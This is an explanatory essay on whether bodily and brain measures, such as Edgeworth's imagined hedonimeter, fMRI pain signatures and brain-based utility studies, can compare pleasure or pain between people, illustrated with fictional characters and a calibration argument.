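Rosa, Ira and Jill each have to turn a feeling into a number, and Ann can't see how they do it. She wouldn't need their numbers if she had an instrument that measured pleasure directly. The economist Francis Edgeworth (1845–1926) imagined one, a hedonimeter that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. According to *Retrospectives* (Colander, 2007), he thought utility was directly measurable and that new developments in "physio-psychology" would provide a way to measure it.

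Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, return to the idea and propose a scale. They use time to measure pleasure, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern used chances to measure strength of preference. In a simple version, if Ben finds half an hour of hot curry followed by half an hour of feeling neutral exactly as good as an hour of mild curry, then the hot curry is twice as pleasant for him as the mild. This works only if he gives duration its full weight, which people in the cold-water experiment did not. The method also leaves open how many of Ben's units equal one of Carl's.

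In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis (2005) considered the most promising bodily measure of momentary feeling to be the difference in electrical activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, recorded through the scalp. They thought a portable version was technically feasible, so a hedonimeter seemed close. But they said the measure reflected both the balance of good and bad feelings and the tendency to approach or avoid things. These don't always go together. An angry man feels bad but still wants to approach the person who insulted him, and people can crave things they don't enjoy.

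### What a fast pulse shows

Researchers usually sort bodily measures by whether they reflect arousal (how stirred up a person is) or valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is). *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis of how people calm themselves, gives the usual classification. Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, and pupil size mainly reflect arousal. Facial muscle activity and the strength of a person's startle at a sudden noise reflect valence.

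Ben's sweat is therefore evidence that the curry has stirred him up, which he and Ann could agree on. His pulse is harder to interpret. The same paper lists heart rate among the measures of valence, and that may hold on average in a laboratory where little else changes, but the burning in Ben's mouth can also raise his pulse, whether or not he likes the curry. If the pulse rises in 80 per cent of people who dislike the dish and 80 per cent of people who like it, a fast pulse is no evidence either way. If it rises in 75 per cent of those who like it, a fast pulse lowers the chance that Ben likes the curry only from 50 to 48 per cent.

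Electrodes over the muscle that draws the eyebrows together can pick up frowns too slight to see. They would give Ann a more precise record of Ben's grimace, but that wouldn't solve her problem, because she had already noticed the grimace.

A combination of bodily measures might identify an emotion when a single measure is ambiguous. Anger, fear and disgust, for example, may each have their own pattern of heartbeat, sweat and breathing. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this the fingerprints hypothesis. It allows each emotion's pattern to vary somewhat, as two prints from one finger do, but holds that the pattern is distinctive enough to identify the emotion. Siegel and colleagues could not confirm the hypothesis in a 2018 meta-analysis, according to the paper on calming oneself.

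Failing to find distinct patterns across many studies doesn't prove that there are none. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched short films meant to produce five emotions. The researchers looked for recurring bodily states without using the order of the films, and found that the states clustered in some films more than in others. But everybody saw the films in the same order, so tiredness may have produced some of the clustering. To use such states, Ann would also need them to be the same across people and occasions, which Siegel and colleagues could not confirm.

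### A brain pattern for pain

For decades scientists looked for emotions in particular parts of the brain, such as fear in the amygdala and disgust in the insula. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* reports that these regions are involved in these emotions but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Researchers now look for patterns spread across many regions, usually with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve activity.

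In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues published the best-known pattern, the Neurologic Pain Signature. It assigns a fixed weight to each small cube of brain tissue in regions that earlier research had linked to pain. To score a scan, a researcher multiplies the activity in each cube by its weight and adds up the results.

*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* summarises four fMRI studies in which, for 90 to 100 per cent of the people tested, the score distinguished bodily pain from harmless warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain, and distress at pictures connected with a romantic or social rejection. The score followed what people felt more closely than it followed the stimulus, and the opioid painkiller remifentanil reduced it substantially.

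These percentages compare a person's painful moments with that same person's painless ones, so they would be just as high if one person's scores were all five times another's. The studies also didn't separate how intense a pain is from how unpleasant it is, because the two usually go together, with a correlation above 0.9. In Ben and Dana, they may not go together. If Ann could scan Ben at dinner, a high score would mean that the curry burns him, which he would readily admit, but it wouldn't show whether he finds the burn unpleasant.

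A second pattern might come closer to her question. Weaver (2015), in *Brain Signature Predicts Negative Emotion in Individuals*, describes how Luke Chang, Wager and others used distressing photographs to find a pattern that predicts how intense a person's negative emotion is. If Ben scored high for pain and low for negative emotion, Ann would have some reason to think the burn didn't upset him. She still wouldn't know that he enjoyed it, and a pattern found using photographs might not apply to eating chilli. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* points to a wider difficulty with such patterns. Researchers choose the emotions in advance, then pick pictures or films that should produce the most typical cases of each, so they are unlikely to capture an untypical pleasure like Ben's.

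*A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* tested several of the brain patterns on volunteers who received painful heat, and none predicted how much pain showed on a volunteer's face. The researchers found a new pattern that did, and it overlapped little or not at all with the others. How much pain a person shows and how much they report seem to depend on partly different processes, which gives Ann another reason to distrust her reading of Ben's face.

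### One temperature, many ratings

To compare Ben with Carl, Ann needs a measure that is higher in whichever of them feels more. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* (Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether brain activity is such a measure. The researchers applied heat of 48 °C to 101 healthy people aged 14 and over, and did not exclude anyone for being unusually sensitive or insensitive to pain. Ratings of the same heat ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale and averaged 3.92. Most of the participants also received painful cold and heard a loud tone.

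| Stimulus | People | Range of ratings | Did brain activity differ between a stronger and a weaker stimulus? | Was brain activity related to differences between people's ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 48 °C | 101 | 0.07 to 10 | Yes | No |
| Cold, 0.5 °C | 73 | 0 to 6.82 | Yes | No |
| Tone, 90 decibels | 97 | 0 to 7.94 | Yes | Yes |

The scanner could detect the difference between 47 and 48 °C within the same person. But people who rated the heat 9 did not, on average, have a stronger response than people who rated it 2. The pain signature rose in all 101 people, but its correlation with their ratings was 0.002. A new pattern that Hoeppli and colleagues fitted to their own data did little better, with a correlation of 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. With 101 people, a correlation near zero is consistent with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.2, so there may be a weak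 relationship, but it wouldn't help Ann compare two friends.

Some smaller studies had found a relationship. One, from 2003, was led by Coghill, who also worked on the 2022 study. It found stronger responses in several brain regions in people who were highly sensitive to pain than in less sensitive people, but each group had only six people. That study also applied the heat for longer and used a different scanner. Hoeppli and colleagues reply that if such details can change the brain response so much while people's ratings stay similar, the response is a poor marker of pain. They mention more promising findings in chronic pain, from measures of how activity in different regions rises and falls together.

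Hoeppli and colleagues reject the idea that everyone felt much the same pain but used the rating scale differently. People with high and low ratings did not differ in anxiety, depression or their tendency to dwell on pain. Those with low ratings also needed a larger rise above 43 °C before they reliably reported a change, as one would expect if they felt less. This is reasonable evidence, though the temperature test relied on the same ratings. A person who rates all her pain within a small part of the scale might also need a larger rise before her ratings clearly changed.

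The tone matters for Bartoshuk's method, which uses loudness as a standard for comparing tastes. People rated the same tone very differently, and those who found it louder had stronger responses in the part of the brain that processes sound. So it probably doesn't sound equally loud to everyone. These differences matter little when researchers compare large groups whose hearing is similar on average, but they could distort a comparison between two people, such as Ann and Ben.

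### What calibration leaves open

Better scanners might one day find a signal that follows feeling closely in everybody. Ann would still have a problem. Suppose that for each person

signal = *a* + *b* × feeling,

where *a* is the signal when the person feels nothing and *b* is how much it rises with each unit of feeling. To learn what a signal means, researchers have to compare it with something, and usually that is the person's own ratings. *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain* describes a typical procedure. Before scanning anyone, the researchers found the temperatures that each participant rated as low, medium and high pain, which averaged 42.0, 44.7 and 47.3 °C. This ensured that "medium pain" stood for the same rating in everyone, but not necessarily for the same feeling.

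A rating depends on feeling through the formula used earlier, *c* + *d* × feeling. Solving that for the feeling and putting the result into the formula for the signal gives

signal = (*a* − *bc*/*d*) + (*b*/*d*) × rating.

If researchers plot a person's signals against their ratings, the slope of the line is *b*/*d*. The slope could be 2 for both Ira and Jill even if, for each unit of feeling, Ira's signal rises by 2 and his rating by 1 (*b* = 2, *d* = 1), while Jill's signal rises by 4 and her rating by 2 (*b* = 4, *d* = 2). On their evening out, both their signals rise by 8 and both their ratings by 4. Ira's feeling has grown by 4 and Jill's by only 2, but nothing in the scans or the ratings shows this difference, and more scans would only make the estimate of the slope more precise.

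Ann can use the scanner to solve the problem of scales if she assumes that *b* is the same for everyone. In the last section's example, Ira's *d* was 1 and Jill's was 0.5. If *b* is 2 for both, the slopes are 2 for Ira and 4 for Jill, and Ann can work out that each of Jill's points stands for twice as much feeling as each of Ira's. But Jill's slope would also be 4 if she used the scale exactly as Ira does and had a *b* of 4. Comparing signals across people therefore means assuming that feeling produces signal in the same way in each person's body.

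A nurse can compare two patients' fevers by using one thermometer on both, or by using two thermometers that she has checked in the same glass of water. Nobody can compare Ira's and Jill's feelings this way, because nobody can put the same feeling into both of them. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a philosophical text, argues that the thermometer comparison is mistaken, because if utility were like a fever, comparing people would never have been a problem. On its account, the problem exists because there are different subjects, not because their minds are hidden. This is right about decision utility, since Jill's ranking of her options contains no quantity to measure. Felt pleasure may well be a quantity, as Edgeworth thought. If so, comparison is difficult because each instrument is attached to one person and can't be used on another.

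### Rich and poor in the scanner

Matsumori, Iijima and colleagues (2021) nevertheless used brain signals to compare people's utilities. They scanned participants playing gambling games and found that activity in a region in the middle of the frontal lobes changed with expected utility. For the same amount of money, this activity was larger in people from poorer households. Robbins had thought that nobody could observe such a difference between rich and poor.

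Comparing the two groups requires a weaker assumption than comparing Ira with Jill. If *b* varies from person to person but is unrelated to income, the variation averages out, and the ratio between the groups' signals equals the ratio between their feelings. The ratio would mislead only if poverty, or something that goes with it, changed *b*. Stress or poor health might do so, because fMRI depends on blood flow.

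As a check, Matsumori and colleagues asked uninvolved people, whom they called impartial spectators, to estimate how much pleasure the participants got. The ratio of the estimates matched the ratio of the signals. That is encouraging, but the spectators were observers like Ann, and they may have shared the common belief that money matters more to the poor. Since the instrument is meant to replace guessing, it would be odd to use their guesses as the standard for it. The signal also came from gambles, so it may reflect how much people wanted the money more than how much they enjoyed it.

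The work continues in a Japanese project that aims to develop brain measures of happiness that can be compared between people. The project is funded by JST, a government agency, which has published an account of it up to the 2023 financial year. JST's *Progress Report* states that brain scans from the ABCD study, a large database, also show the value of extra money falling as income rises, but it doesn't give the size of the effect.

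*Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* examined the observer's brain instead. People watched others make choices, learned their preferences and then made decisions for the group. A pattern of activity low in the front of the observers' brains represented different people's preferences on a common scale. This shows that people do compare others' preferences in this way. Ann does so when she chooses between the concert and the curry, though she could still misjudge where Jill's preferences fall on the scale.

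### How far shared biology goes

People's similar nerves, similar brains and common ancestry give us reason to think that *b* doesn't vary wildly between them. A participant in *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the question to whether other people have minds. We infer that they do because they are built as we are, and the same reasoning makes it unlikely that two people with similar behaviour and brain activity differ enormously in how strongly they want things. This reasoning applies Harsanyi's similarity postulate to the link between feeling and signal.

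The reply can hold even if *b* varies somewhat between people. Suppose everyone's *b* is within 25 per cent of the average. If the curry raises Jill's signal three times as much as the concert raises Ira's, her gain in feeling is between 1.8 and 5 times his, so Ann should choose the curry. If it raises her signal only 1.5 times as much, her gain is between 0.9 and 2.5 times his, and Ann can't be sure who gains more. Signals could therefore show who gains more when one person has much more at stake, even though nobody can calibrate them exactly.

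Measurements of the body and brain could help with some unusual people. A supertaster's tongue differs from other people's. If her brain turns feelings into measurable signals in the usual way, a stronger signal would correctly show that the curry burns her more. The same would hold for Jill if she feels everything three times as strongly as Ira. Comparing her own ratings with each other could not reveal that difference.

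But the reply is weakest when the person's brain is what's unusual. Hoeppli and colleagues mention that people can still feel pain after substantial damage to the regions that process it, so a score based on those regions could be low while the person suffers. They also suggest that different systems may produce pain even in healthy people, and more often than researchers had thought. If so, *b* could vary a good deal among people who seem ordinary.

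Infants are another difficult case because they can't rate their pain. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* reports that their brains respond to painful stimuli in broadly the same way as adults' brains, but with more activity on both sides of the brain. Earlier studies found that infants had activity in some regions where adults had none, and no activity in others, such as the amygdala. The resemblance is good evidence that the infant's brain registers the stimulus, but much weaker evidence of how bad it feels.

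People at the far end of the range may also be missing from the research. In the study that set each person's temperatures in advance, the researchers sent four participants home before the scans because three gave ratings that didn't follow the heat reliably enough and one could tolerate more than 50 °C. They had good reasons, including safety, but a pattern derived from everyone else may not fit a person they excluded. For Ben, researchers would need a pattern that distinguishes a burn someone enjoys from one they hate. To find it, they would have to ask people whether they enjoy the burn and scan those who do.
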